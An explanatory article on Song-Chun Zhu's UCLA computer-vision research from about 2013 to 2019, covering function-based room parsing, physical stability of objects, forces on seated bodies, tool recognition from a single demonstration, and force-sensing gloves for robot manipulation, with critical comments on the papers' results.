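# Song-Chun Zhu's research on physics, function and tool use in scene understanding

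## The question the UCLA papers asked about scenes

Song-Chun Zhu is a computer scientist whose laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied scene understanding, which means working out from images or depth data what a place contains, how its contents fit together and what can happen there. According to his official Peking University profile, *Song-Chun Zhu*, he came to UCLA in 2002, won the Marr Prize, a leading award in computer vision, in 2003 for work on image parsing, and moved to Beijing in 2020. Between about 2013 and 2019, his laboratory built programs that went beyond naming objects to estimate what holds an object up, what forces act on it and what a person could use it for.

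Yibiao Zhao wrote the early papers on rooms with Song-Chun Zhu. Yixin Zhu, one of Song-Chun Zhu's doctoral students, led the work on tools and on the forces that act on a seated body. Yixin Zhu's dissertation, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), gives an idea of the laboratory's range. It covers cracking nuts, comfortable chairs, containers, the flow of warm air through a room, and computer-generated bedrooms. Bo Zheng and Katsushi Ikeuchi of the University of Tokyo joined the group for the papers on physical stability. Siyuan Huang, Hangxin Liu and Mark Edmonds joined later. Huang worked on reconstructing rooms in 3D, and Liu and Edmonds worked on teaching robots to handle objects.

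### "What" and "where"

The neuroscientist David Marr opened *Vision* (1982) by asking what it means to see, and gave what he called the plain man's answer, "to know what is where by looking." That answer fairly describes most vision research around 2012. Researchers wrote programs that labelled the objects in a photograph and located them, either by drawing a box around each one (detection) or by assigning pixels to categories (segmentation). A typical detector slid a window across the image and compared the patch inside it with learned examples of how, say, a chair looks. Marr added that the brain also has to represent what it finds in a form that can guide decisions about thought and action, and Zhu's group was mostly interested in that part.

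These detectors did poorly on furniture. Zhao and Zhu (2013), in *Scene Parsing by Integrating Function, Geometry and Appearance Models*, cite the results of VOC2012, a public contest with twenty object categories, where the best programs scored 19.5% at detecting chairs and 22.6% at segmenting them. Deep neural networks took over object detection shortly afterwards, so these scores reflect only the methods of that time. Zhao and Zhu argued that the scores were low because chairs look too different from one another, and from one viewpoint to the next, to be recognized by appearance alone. Some groups were already recovering the walls of a room and the boxes that its furniture would fit into. But Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond Point Clouds* (2013), objected that the usual approach left out volume, support and stability, which a robot needs to know about before it grasps or moves anything.

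*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a review that the laboratory wrote with a colleague at MIT, illustrates the gap with a picture of a dog standing on a glass table. A detector is likely to miss the table because glass is hard to see, but it can still label the dog and draw an accurate box around it. That answer would get full marks in a detection contest, but it is absurd as an account of the scene because it leaves the dog in mid-air. A person knows that dogs do not float and concludes that something solid must be under the paws. Most of the evidence for the table comes from the dog's position and knowledge of gravity, with very little from the table's own pixels. The review presents the picture as an example of what a vision system should be able to do, not as a result from one of the laboratory's programs.

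### Affordance and functionality

The papers asked about both support and use, and use involves two concepts, affordance and functionality. An affordance is what an object allows a particular actor to do with it, such as sit on it or grip it. Functionality is what an object can do to other things, or what it is for. For Zhu and colleagues, affordances depend directly on the actor, while functionality is a permanent property of the object. They also scored common objects on whether a hand could manipulate them and whether they could change the state of other objects, then mapped the objects by their average scores.

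Functionality and affordance are hard to tell apart when people use ordinary tools, because a hammer is designed for both the nail and the human hand. In one of the review's examples, a person swings a hammer successfully and a robot with a two-finger gripper copies the motion. Two fingers cannot hold the handle firmly during the swing, so the hammer slips and the attempt fails. The hammer's head is as hard and heavy as before, so its functionality has not changed. The robot lacks an affordance, because its gripper cannot swing this hammer firmly as a five-fingered hand can. A better hammer head would not help, but a different grip or another way of delivering the same force might.

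Zhu and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether functionality depends on the user. When they discuss the gripper, they write that an object need not have the same functionality and affordance for a robot as for a human, which implies that it does. Their stricter definition is more useful because it distinguishes having the wrong tool from having the wrong hand.

### Earlier attempts

These ideas were decades old. Zhu and colleagues trace the first formal use of physics in computer vision to Lawrence Roberts, who in 1963 worked out how a computer could recover a 3D world of simple blocks from a picture. In 2010, Abhinav Gupta and colleagues applied the blocks idea to photographs of outdoor scenes. According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2010 program inferred rough volumes from a single image, along with which volumes hid others and which supported others. The physics was qualitative,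 so the program could represent one block resting on another, but not how hard someone would have to push to bring the upper one down.

The interest in use comes from psychology. James Gibson, who coined the word "affordance", argued in 1977 that people perceive what a thing offers them without first deciding what kind of thing it is. Zhu and colleagues open their own discussion with a passage in which he wrote, "You do not have to classify and label things." Computer vision programs usually classify objects first, but a program that followed this idea might find the places to sit in a room before it has a reliable chair detector, or without ever having one. Gibson also held that this perception is direct and needs no processing of the sensory signal. The UCLA work adopts his subject but not this theory, since its programs do a great deal of processing between the image and the answer.

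Functional definitions also appealed to researchers in artificial intelligence. Patrick Winston and colleagues pointed out that one description of what a cup does covers every possible cup, while there are endless physical descriptions of cups. In 1991, Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer applied this idea to chairs. Zhu and colleagues credit them with the first work to define an object category purely by function, with no explicit model of a chair's shape or structure.

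Twenty years later Grabner, Gall and Van Gool, in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (2011), tried something similar on 3D representations of scenes. Their program places a model of a sitting human body at different positions in the scene and looks for places where the body is in close contact with a surface without cutting into it. They treated function as a cue to be used alongside appearance from the start. Their experiments covered only sitting. An account of a whole room has to deal with many objects at once, including some that matter because of what stands next to them.

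### Parsing a room by its activities

Zhu's laboratory described whole rooms with parse graphs, which list the parts of a scene or action and the relations between them. The term comes from grammar. A linguist parses a sentence by splitting it into phrases and the phrases into words, following rules about what each piece can contain. A scene grammar has similar rules for rooms, and a parse of a photograph is one way of applying them that accounts for what the photograph shows.

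The levels of the hierarchy are a choice. In an earlier grammar, Zhao and Zhu (2011), in *Image Parsing with Stochastic Scene Grammar*, went from the category of the scene to 3D foreground and background, then to flat faces such as windows and doors, and finally to lines. Apart from the top level this is all geometry. Their 2013 paper puts human activity in the middle. A room divides into the activities it serves, each activity into pieces of furniture, each piece into parts, and each part corresponds to a simple 3D shape, usually a box. A bedroom, for instance, contains a sleeping area, the sleeping area contains a bed and perhaps a nightstand, and the bed consists of a mattress and perhaps a headboard. (The 2013 paper has "parse tree" for the result. The tree comes with extra links between neighbours, such as the usual distance from bed to nightstand.)

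Given an image I, the program looks for the parse pt with the highest probability, which Zhao and Zhu split into three factors:

P(pt | I) ∝ P(F) · P(G | F) · P(I | G)

F stands for the functional labels, G for the 3D shapes and I for the image. The first factor, P(F), measures how plausible the labels are before anyone looks at the image. Zhao and Zhu wrote the grammar's rules by hand and counted how often each one applied in labelled photographs of bedrooms and living rooms from the SUN dataset. For example, if 60 of 100 labelled sleeping areas had a bed with a nightstand, that rule would get a probability of 0.6. P(F) is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in the parse.

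P(G | F) measures how well the shapes suit the labels, and it contains most of the paper's notion of affordance. Zhao and Zhu collected 3D furniture models with real-world measurements and fitted a distribution of sizes to each kind of part, using mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves so that a king-size bed and a smaller standard one could both count as normal. A box about 18 inches tall is comfortable to sit on whatever it looks like, and a "table" six feet tall is useless to anyone sitting in front of it. Real sizes also varied less than apparent sizes in photographs, which is a good reason to compare them in 3D. The same factor includes the typical relative positions of parts and of neighbouring objects, and it heavily penalises boxes that overlap or stick out through a wall.

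The last factor, P(I | G), measures how well the proposed boxes match the picture. The program projects the boxes back onto the image and compares them with the line segments, surface orientations, and rough separation of foreground from background that standard detectors found there. It calculates sizes in inches from a single photograph by using the vanishing points of the room's straight lines and assuming that the camera was 4.5 feet above the floor.

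There are far too many possible parses to try them all, so the program searches them with a random sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps one parse at a time and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Some proposals work upwards from the image, combining line segments into boxes and giving boxes labels such as "bed". Others work downwards from the labels. Once the program has a bed, it tries adding a nightstand beside it or a headboard behind it, even where the image gives only weak evidence for one. The program accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new parse explains the whole scene. A chair and a nightstand can be boxes of nearly the same size, but a bed next to the box makes "nightstand" the more likely label.

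Zhao and Zhu compared their object detection with that of a 2012 program by Luca Del Pero and colleagues, using the UCB dataset of 340 indoor images with hand-labelled objects. Precision is the share of a program's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds.

| Program | Box-shaped furniture: precision (recall) | Flat objects: precision (recall) |
|---|---|---|
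| Del Pero and colleagues, 2012 | 31.0% (20.1%) | 27.7% (19.7%) |
| Zhao and Zhu, without downward proposals | 30.8% (24.3%) | 28.1% (18.5%) |
| Zhao and Zhu, full program | 34.8% (29.7%) | 28.1% (18.7%) |

The downward proposals raised precision on furniture by 4 points and recall by more than 5, but made almost no difference on pictures, windows and doors. This is what one would expect if the gain came from knowledge of activities, since a sleeping area predicts a nightstand much better than it predicts a window. The program also confused beds with sofas less often, which Zhao and Zhu attributed to its deciding at the same time whether the room was a bedroom or a living room. On a separate task, distinguishing the walls, floor and ceiling, it labelled 82.8% of pixels correctly on the UCB images and 85.5% on a second dataset, against 81.6% and 83.8% for the best earlier programs. Despite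 these improvements, the full program still missed about 70% of the furniture, and roughly two in three of its furniture detections were wrong.

It is less clear how much the results show about function. The test covered beds, cabinets, tables and sofas but not chairs, the paper's opening example, so the results cannot be compared with the 19.5% from VOC2012. The scoring checked only whether the program had found the right object and named it correctly, which is still "what" and "where". Nobody checked whether a person could sit or sleep on the things it found. The program also never places a body in the room, whereas Grabner and colleagues did. "Affordance" here means having the usual dimensions of a bed or a table, with an average adult as the unstated actor, and under that assumption there is no difference between affordance and functionality.

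One of the failures in Zhao and Zhu's paper shows that the program depends on size. The camera was higher than 4.5 feet, so the program got the scale of the room wrong and reported a bed much larger than the real one.

The model also contains very little physics. Its general physical constraints are that two objects cannot occupy the same space and that furniture has to stay inside the room. It does not check whether an object would stay where the parse puts it. In a paper at the same 2013 conference, Zheng and colleagues, including Zhao and Zhu, treated a parse as valid only if the objects in it would not fall.

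## Physical stability and force in indoor scenes

Zheng and colleagues assumed that people arrange rooms so that things stay put. When an object in a program's interpretation of a room would fall, a likely reason is that the program has split one object into several. In one of their scans, a desk lamp came out as three separate pieces, which would collapse unless they were joined. In his dissertation, *A Quest for Visual Commonsense*, Yibiao Zhao gives the rule that an object that is unstable on its own must belong with its neighbours or be fixed to whatever supports it.

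The program's input is a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured on the visible surfaces of a scene. The points come from a single depth image or from a longer scan with a Kinect, a cheap camera that records RGB-D data (colour images with a measured distance for each pixel). Surface points have no weight and cannot fall, so the program first turns them into solids.

### From surface points to solid pieces

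The program grows regions from a few seed points and fits each region with a plane or a simple curved surface. It describes each surface with a function that is zero on the surface, negative on the inner side and positive on the outer side. At this stage, it represents a box seen from one corner as three unconnected faces.

To reunite them, the program draws random line segments between neighbouring regions and samples points along them. If more than 60% of the points lie inside both surfaces, it merges the regions, which Zheng and colleagues call "convexly" connected. The top and side of a box merge because a line between them runs through the box, but the seat and backrest of a chair stay separate for now because a line between them runs through open air.

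The next step fills in the volume. The program divides space into voxels (small cubes) aligned with the room's three main perpendicular directions, and takes the direction closest to the sensor's vertical axis as the direction of gravity. Any voxel hidden behind a visible surface might be part of an object, so the program searches from it in six directions for the nearest visible surfaces. If enough of them belong to the same region, it assigns the voxel to that region. This produces primitives, simple solid pieces with a volume, a mass and a base to rest on.

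### Energy barriers and the stability score

An object at rest is at a local minimum of its potential energy. To tip a chair over, a person must raise its centre of mass until it balances on two legs, after which it falls by itself. The energy barrier is the least work needed to push an object out of its present resting state. The energy release is the energy the object loses between the top of the barrier and its next resting state. Zheng and colleagues consider two ways over the barrier. The object can tip, which takes work to lift its centre of mass, or slide to an edge, which takes work to overcome friction.

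They combine the two quantities in a stability score for an object a in a state x, given a disturbance that can do an amount of work W:

S(a, x, W) = the largest possible energy release, if the lowest energy barrier is at most W; otherwise 0

The name is misleading, because a high S means an unstable object. The score is also a worst case in two ways, since it is calculated for a push in the easiest direction and for the worst possible fall.

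As an invented example, suppose a 0.3 kg cup stands 0.2 m from the edge of a desk 0.75 m high, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the value Zheng and colleagues use for common indoor materials such as wood. Pushing the cup to the edge takes 0.3 × 0.3 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.2 m, or about 0.18 J. The fall then releases 0.3 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.75 m, or about 2.2 J. A disturbance of 0.1 J cannot get the cup to the edge, so S is 0. For a disturbance of 0.5 J, S is 2.2 J.

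The paper gives the friction term as the coefficient times the distance, omitting the cup's weight. For this cup, that gives 0.06, which is a length, not an amount of work. If it were read as joules, the 0.1 J disturbance would be enough to push the cup off, and a full jug would slide as easily as an empty cup. The calculation above includes the weight.

### Deciding which pieces belong together

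The program now links touching primitives in a contact graph, in which each primitive is a node and each contact is a line between two nodes. It then gives every primitive a label, and primitives in contact that share a label count as one rigid object. For a contact graph G, the best set of labels L is the one that minimizes

E(L | G, W) = Σ [ S(O, x(O), W) + 0.1 f₁(O) + 0.1 f₂(O) + 0.7 f₃(O) ]

where the sum runs over all the resulting objects O.

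The S term favours groupings in which little would fall. The three penalties prevent the useless solution of gluing the whole room into a single block. The first, f₁, grows with the volume of the object, and the second, f₂, grows with the irregularity of its surface. The third and heaviest, f₃, compares the area of a supporting surface with the area where the two pieces touch. A cup covers a tiny part of a desk and should be free to move around on it, so gluing the two together incurs a large penalty.

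The result also depends on W. In one of the paper's examples, the program leaves a piece of furniture free at a low disturbance and fixes it to the floor at a higher one. Whether a chair is actually attached to the floor doesn't depend on how large a disturbance we assume, although the program's behavior makes some sense for a room in an earthquake zone.

Like Zhao and Zhu's parser, the program searches by proposing random changes. Changing one label at a time would be slow, because moving a single table leg into the right group may not help until the other legs are moved too. The program therefore uses Swendsen-Wang sampling, which relabels clusters of pieces together. In each round, it randomly keeps or cuts each contact between pieces of the same current object, with a probability that depends on how much of the two faces touch. The pieces that remain connected form clusters. The program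 picks one cluster at random, gives all its pieces a new label, and accepts or rejects the change according to how it affects the total.

### How well the grouping worked

Zheng and colleagues tested the physical reasoning on 13 offices and residential rooms they scanned with a Kinect and labelled by hand. They measured how often the program correctly identified fixed joints (pieces that belong to one rigid object) and support relations (one object resting on another).

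| Method | Fixed joints | Support relations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based baseline | 20.5% | 42.2% |
| Physical reasoning with a greedy search | 66% | 60.3% |
| Physical reasoning with Swendsen-Wang sampling | 81.8% | 78.1% |

For fixed joints, physical reasoning produced most of the improvement, and the better search added another 16 points. For support relations, the two contributed about equally. The baseline used 3D features similar to those in an earlier program by Nathan Silberman and colleagues, so the table does not directly compare the method with that program. The evaluation also takes the primitives from the first stage as given, so the scores measure the grouping more than the full process of extracting objects from a scan.

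The other tests covered the geometry. On three computer-generated indoor scenes, where the true volumes were known, the program filled in the objects' voxels with 94.1% precision and 87.4% recall. Keeping only the visible surface gave 98.5% precision but 7.8% recall, while filling all the hidden space gave 47.7% precision and 95.1% recall. On the NYU dataset of 1,449 RGB-D images, adding physical reasoning to the geometric stage made the object outlines more accurate.

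In one room, the program wrongly merged a ball with the arm of a sofa. A light touch would indeed have sent the ball to the floor, but someone really had left it there. In another, the geometric stage merged the bottom of an empty Kinect box with the shelf under it, and the later stage could not correct the error because it could only join pieces, not split them. When a scan has holes, stability can favour a false shape as well as a true one. For example, the program filled in solid matter under a chair, which kept the chair upright but made its shape inaccurate.

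Thirteen rooms is a small sample, and the penalty weights were set by hand. It is fair to count the absence of supervised training as an advantage, although the weights and the choice of W also carry information about what rooms are like. I think the ball is a more serious problem than either of these, because the method cannot recognize an object as precarious if the penalty for gluing it down is low enough.

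*3D-Based Reasoning with Blocks, Support, and Stability* (Jia, Gallagher and colleagues, 2013) presented a similar idea at the same conference. Its program fits 3D blocks to the segments of an RGB-D image and looks for an arrangement that matches the data and does not topple. It optimizes the segments, blocks, support relations and stability together, so it can redraw the segments if the arrangement is unstable. In principle, this could correct a mistake like the box fused to the shelf, but the program represents shape more coarsely because it treats everything as a block. Jia and colleagues found that reasoning about stability improved the segmentation of both controlled and real indoor scenes, which independently supports the assumption behind the UCLA work.

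### Objects that might fall

A year later, the same group looked for objects in a room that are at risk of falling (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2014, *Detecting potential falling objects by inferring human action and natural disturbance*). Their method should find the ball on the sofa arm, which counted as a mistake for the 2013 program.

The method introduces a disturbance field, a map of how strongly something is likely to knock an object at each place in the room. Sources of disturbance include earthquakes, wind and people. The program predicts the paths people would take through the room and adds typical body movements from motion-capture recordings. An object at the edge of a table or beside a walkway gets a higher disturbance value than one in the middle of the table, under it or in a corner. In the invented example, moving the cup to 5 cm from the edge would lower its energy barrier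 to about 0.04 J, and if the edge faces a walkway, the likely disturbance would also rise.

*Single View 3D Reconstruction and Parsing Using Geometric Commonsense for Scene Understanding*, a UCLA dissertation that includes this work, reports a "human level recognition rate" for potential falling objects in realistic indoor scenes. A 2015 journal paper combined the two lines of work. Zhu and colleagues write in their 2020 review that the program first groups pieces into stable objects, then gives each object an "unsafety" score based on the disturbance field. They suggest that a rescue robot could use this information to move through a damaged building without bringing anything down.

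### Support in a single photograph

All of these programs used measured depth. In *Holistic 3D Scene Parsing and Reconstruction from a Single RGB Image*, Huang, Qi and colleagues (2018) tried to reconstruct a room from one ordinary colour photograph. Their program fills a 3D room with computer models of furniture, renders it, and compares the result with the depth, surface directions and object outlines that neural networks estimate from the photograph. It then adjusts the room, and renders and compares it again.

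The physics is simpler than in 2013. For each object and its supporter, the program adds two penalties, one equal to the share of the object's base that does not lie over the supporter and the other based on the vertical gap between them. A lamp with half its base beyond the edge of a nightstand gets an overhang penalty of 0.5. Another term favours common pairings, such as a lamp on a nightstand, and further penalties apply to objects that overlap or stick out of the room. The program does not calculate a centre of mass or an energy barrier, so a tall, narrow vase and a low bowl can get the same score. The support term let Huang and colleagues drop the common assumption that every object stands on the floor.

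They also placed imagined people in the room, which Zhao and Zhu's parser had not done. The program adds a skeleton of 25 joints to each group of objects that serves an activity, then checks whether the objects' distances, heights and orientations suit the skeleton. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Holistic++ Scene Understanding*, extended the method to people who are visible in the photograph. If someone is sitting, the position of their hips is good evidence of where the chair is, and the chair helps to locate the person. Chen and colleagues learned these spatial relations from 772,229 labelled frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

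Their program outperformed earlier ones at reconstructing scenes and estimating poses on three datasets. They also tested the model with parts removed and found that the relations between people and objects improved the reconstruction, while the physical terms made the results more plausible. Without those terms, objects could end up floating in the air. But the program initially chooses each object's supporter from the objects it has already detected and the surfaces of the room, so that step would not discover the unseen glass table under the dog in the review's example.

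### Which program used a physics simulator?

In the 2020 review, Zhu and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Zheng's group as the first recent work in computer vision to use "an actual physics simulator". The 2013 paper does not support this. Zheng and colleagues wrote that physics engines, the programs that calculate how objects move in games and animations, required too much computation to be used for measuring stability. They calculated energy barriers directly instead, and used an engine to illustrate how the ungrouped lamp would fall. At the time, they made the more defensible claim that theirs was the first explicit mathematical model of object stability in this line of research.

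Other work made simulation part of inference. The review describes Galileo, a 2015 system by Jiajun Wu and colleagues that repeatedly runs a physics engine to estimate properties such as mass and friction from video. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Exploit Stability for 3D Scene Parsing*, used an engine while training a neural network to parse scenes, and *DSO* (2025) uses simulated stability scores to train a generator of 3D objects. The clearest example from UCLA is a 2016 paper on chairs by Yixin Zhu, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to bring state-of-the-art, physically accurate simulation to scene understanding. Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu also wrote the review, which gives the credit to work from 2013.

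### Forces on a seated body

In *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues wanted to explain why people choose one seat over another. Earlier chair detectors, such as Grabner and colleagues', checked whether a sitting body would fit. A stone ledge and an armchair can both pass that test, though most people would prefer the armchair.

The program needs solid 3D models of both the human body and the room. The researchers recorded sitting people with a Kinect and reduced their postures to seven average poses. They turned each pose from a stick figure into a soft body with more than 2,000 vertices, divided into 14 parts such as the head, hips and lower arms. They also converted scans of rooms into closed surfaces, because the simulation has to test whether a point on the body is inside a piece of furniture.

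The program then lets the body settle under gravity. It finds the forces with the finite element method, which divides a material into small elements (here, tetrahedra) and calculates how each one deforms and pushes on its neighbours. Where the body sinks into a seat, a contact force that grows with the depth pushes it back out. A damping force stops the body from bouncing. Once everything is at rest, the program adds up the contact forces on each of the 14 parts.

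Forces alone do not determine comfort, so the authors learned people's preferences from their choices. They assumed that a person who sits down has made a nearly optimal choice among the available places and postures. For each scene, the program generated more than 4,000 alternatives by putting the seven poses in random positions and orientations, including on desks and on the floor, and discarded those too similar to what the person had done. Each configuration G gets a utility, a number that ranks the options open to a person by how much the person prefers them:

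R(G) = ω · φ(G)

Here φ(G) is a list of features and ω a list of their weights. The features cover the forces on the body, the distances and orientations of nearby objects, and the effort of walking to the seat. The program searches for weights that rank the observed choice above as many of the alternatives as possible. The observed sitters also provide comfort intervals, which are the usual ranges of force on each part of the body. The hips carried force in almost every case, and the upper legs and lower arms often carried a fair amount. The feet often touched something, but with little force.

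With the force features alone, some of the positions the program ranked highest had the person lying on a desk or upside down. Adding the spatial features removed these and turned the sitter towards the monitor. Also accounting for walking distance gave the most natural results. The simulation supplied the new physics, but much of what made the results look like sitting came from information about which way people face and how far they walk.

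In one result, the learned preferences closely followed the demonstration. The person sat in an armchair with their arms on the armrests, and the program then gave low scores to an ordinary chair in the same room because it had no armrests. The person may really prefer armrests, or may just have happened to use them in this chair. Even if we assume that people choose rationally, we can't tell which is true without more observations, ideally of people choosing between chairs with and without arms.

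In a small evaluation, four people ranked the program's highest-scoring poses in six sets of results. The authors plotted these rankings against the program's own but gave no overall accuracy figure. Since the raters saw only these poses, their rankings cannot show how many good seats the program missed. The authors did not compare the calculated forces with readings from pressure sensors, or the program's rankings with those of a purely geometric chair detector. They also treated the furniture, including any cushions, as rigid, and the body as one uniform elastic material without bones.

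## Recognising tools by what they can do

The chair study's central assumption, that a person has chosen well among the available options, came from work on tools a year earlier. In *Understanding Tools* (2015), Zhu, Zhao and Zhu showed a program one video of a person cracking a nut with a hammer. The program then had to find the best object for the same job on another table with no hammer. In the paper's opening example, it picks a wooden table leg.

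A program that had only learned what hammers look like would have no basis for picking the leg. Zhu and colleagues define a task as a change in the physical state of a target, such as a nut or a wall, and a tool as any object a person uses to cause that change. On this definition, a stone is a hammer when someone uses it to do a hammer's job.

### What the program imagines

The program describes an object and its use with a parse graph that has four components:

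- The affordance basis is the part of the tool that the hand holds.
- The functional basis is the part that acts on the target. It can be a single spot (a hammer), an edge (an axe) or a flat area (a shovel).
- The imagined action is a sequence of arm and hand poses, with the path that the tool follows.
- The physical concepts are quantities such as mass, force or pressure that may explain why the tool suits the task.

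Only the object itself appears in the image. The program adds the hand, the swing and the physics.

The program estimates four of the thirteen physical concepts directly. It gets volume from the object's 3D shape, displacement from the path of the movement, and contact area from how the functional basis meets the target. The fourth is material, which it estimates by assigning the object to a category. It derives the other nine from these. Material gives density, and density times volume gives mass. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. Force is mass times acceleration, and pressure is force divided by contact area. The remaining three are momentum, impulse and work.

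To simulate a swing, the program attaches a recorded hand movement to the affordance basis and calculates how the functional basis moves with it. When the hand swings in an arc, points farther from the hand move faster, so holding a hammer right beside its head reduces the calculated force.

The force formula is a simplification. A nut cracks because of the force of the impact, which depends on how abruptly the tool stops, and therefore on the stiffness of the tool and the nut. The formula would give the same force for a rubber mallet and a steel hammer of equal mass swung along the same path.

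### Learning from one choice

The researchers used existing software to interpret the demonstration. KinectFusion, which merges many depth images into one 3D model, reconstructs the tool and the target. Other programs track the objects and the person's skeleton. The system marks the affordance basis where the hand comes close enough to touch the tool, and the functional basis where the tool touches the target.

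It then has to infer why the person chose this tool. Zhu and colleagues make what they call the rational choice assumption, that the person picked nearly the best object, held it in the right place and moved it in the right way. If the person ignored a heavier object on the table, they probably weren't looking for the one with the most mass.

The program scores each combination of tool and use with a ranking function, which has the same form as the one in the chair study:

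R(pg) = ω · φ(pg)

Here φ(pg) lists the values of the physical concepts for the parse graph pg, and ω again holds the weights. The demonstration, pg*, should score higher than every alternative:

ω · φ(pg*) > ω · φ(pgᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

The n alternatives are random combinations of the objects on the table with other grips, contact points and movements. People are not perfectly rational and measurements are noisy, so the program allows some violations but penalises them. Because there is only one demonstration to learn from, Zhu and colleagues simplify the search further by having the program try the concepts one at a time and keep the one for which the fewest alternatives beat the demonstration.

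As an invented example, suppose that a person has three objects to choose from and cracks a nut with the hammer.

| Object | Mass | Acceleration | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer (chosen) | 0.6 kg | 100 m/s² | 60 N |
| Brick | 2 kg | 20 m/s² | 40 N |
| Spoon | 0.05 kg | 150 m/s² | 7.5 N |

The brick would have been a better choice if the person wanted the most mass, and the spoon if they wanted the most acceleration. Mass and acceleration each have one violation and force has none, so the program learns that force matters.

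Without the brick, the hammer would also be the heaviest object on the table, and mass would explain the person's choice as well as force does. The program could still separate the two explanations by generating bad ways to use the hammer. Holding it by the head reduces the force but not the mass, so mass fails the rule that the demonstrated use must score higher than the alternatives. Although the program is given only one video, it learns a good deal from the objects the person rejected and the bad uses it generates.

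A ranking function of this kind also scores a larger quantity higher, without limit. Someone who wants to eat the nut needs enough force to break the shell but not enough to crush the kernel, yet this function would rank a sledgehammer above the hammer. The comfort intervals in the chair study can represent a preference for a moderate amount, but the tool program has no equivalent.

In the real nut-cracking demonstration, with ten candidate objects, force had the fewest violations. The researchers also asked 40 people which concepts were essential to four tasks. The participants mostly named force and momentum for cracking nuts and pressure for chopping wood, but agreed less about shovelling dirt and painting a wall. The program's weights looked similar to their answers, although Zhu and colleagues show the comparison in a chart and give no measure of agreement.

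### Ranking axes, household objects and stones

For the main test, the researchers scanned 452 objects and divided them into conventional tools, household objects and natural stones. Four people ranked candidates from each group for three tasks, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the program's ranking and the average human ranking. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

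| Task and objects | Random use | Use inferred by the program | Best use, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping wood: tools | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Chopping wood: household objects | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Chopping wood: stones | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Shovelling dirt: tools | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shovelling dirt: household objects | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Shovelling dirt: stones | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
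| Painting a wall: tools | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Painting a wall: household objects | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Painting a wall: stones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Working out a sensible use raised the average correlation from about 0.21 to 0.47. The most striking result is the 0.89 for chopping wood with stones, because the program had to apply what it had learned to objects that nobody designed for any purpose. But two of the nine correlations, for painting with tools and with stones, are lower than those for random use. Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as consistent across the three groups of objects, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.25 for household objects and 0.89 for stones on the same task.

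The last column helps to locate the errors. For chopping with conventional tools, giving the program the way people would use each object raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.83, so much of the error came from how it predicted the tools would be held and swung. The same information made no difference for shovelling or painting, and the correlation for painting tools stayed at 0.10. The fault there probably lies in the learned concept, or in what the thirteen concepts leave out, such as how well a brush holds paint.

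The program chose the right direction of movement, out of six, in 89.3% of cases. Its grip was usually close to the one people chose, with average errors of 0.4 to 3.3 cm. It was less reliable at choosing which part of the object should touch the target, where errors ranged from 0.2 cm for shovelling with stones to 7 cm for shovelling with proper tools. An error of 7 cm is enough to put the dirt on the wrong part of a small shovel.

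These tests compare the program's choices with people's opinions about tools. The researchers did not test the stones by chopping wood with them, or have a robot use the tools the program chose. They also did not run an appearance-based recognizer on the same objects. Such a recognizer would probably struggle with stones, but the size of the program's advantage is unknown.

The claim to learn from a single video also needs qualification. Before the video started, the program already had a set of hand poses for gripping, recorded movements for actions such as hammering and shovelling, and the formulas connecting the physical concepts. It learned from the video only which of a short list of quantities mattered. That is still useful to learn from one example, but it is much less than learning to use a tool. Zhu and colleagues limit the method to rigid objects that fit in the hand. It cannot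 handle scissors, which have moving parts, or electrical tools.

### Forces that a camera cannot see

The tool program infers force from size, material and movement. This fails when a hand presses on something that barely moves, because the acceleration is close to zero however hard the hand presses. For example, some child-proof medicine bottles open only when a person pushes down on the cap while twisting, and others only when the person pinches it. On video, either action can look like opening an ordinary bottle.

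The laboratory addressed this by measuring the force directly. *A Glove-based System for Studying Hand-Object Manipulation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2017) describes a fabric glove with 15 motion sensors, which track the hand's pose, and 26 pressure-sensing points on the palm and fingers. The pressure sensors use Velostat, a film whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. In bench tests, pairs of motion sensors measured the angle of a mock joint with an error of about 4° to 6°, and the pressure readings rose as people gripped heavier bottles.

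The glove's force readings distinguished three kinds of cap. Push-and-twist caps produced a strong force on the palm and none at the tip of the thumb. Pinch caps produced a stronger and longer force at the thumb than ordinary caps did. The knuckle of the index finger bent by about 50° for both pinch caps and ordinary ones, so the pose of that finger would not have distinguished them. Because the sensors only measure pressure straight into the glove, Liu and colleagues could measure how hard someone squeezed a lid but not the friction along its surface that turns it.

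*A Reconfigurable Data Glove for Reconstructing Physical and Virtual Grasps* (2023) added modes for virtual reality and physical simulation to the group's design. Measuring force and pose together without hindering the hand is still a research problem. Meta's researchers presented their own glove in *Tactus* (2026) and argued that no existing wearable device measured both well enough while allowing natural movement.

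Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, in *Feeling the Force*, used the UCLA glove to teach a two-armed Baxter robot to open bottles. Their planner combines two sources of advice about what to do next. One is a task grammar learned from labelled demonstrations, which treats actions such as "grasp", "push", "twist" and "pull" as words, and a successful opening as a sentence. The other is a neural network that predicts the next action from the current one and the forces that the robot feels. The planner multiplies their probabilities:

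p(next action) ∝ p(next action | all actions so far) · p(next action | current action, sensor readings)

The robot's gripper senses touch very differently from a human hand, so its readings have to be converted before they can be matched to the glove's. One network compresses the glove's data into eight numbers, and another, trained on about 15 robot examples, converts the robot's readings into the same form. The robot can then look up what a person would do next after feeling something equivalent.

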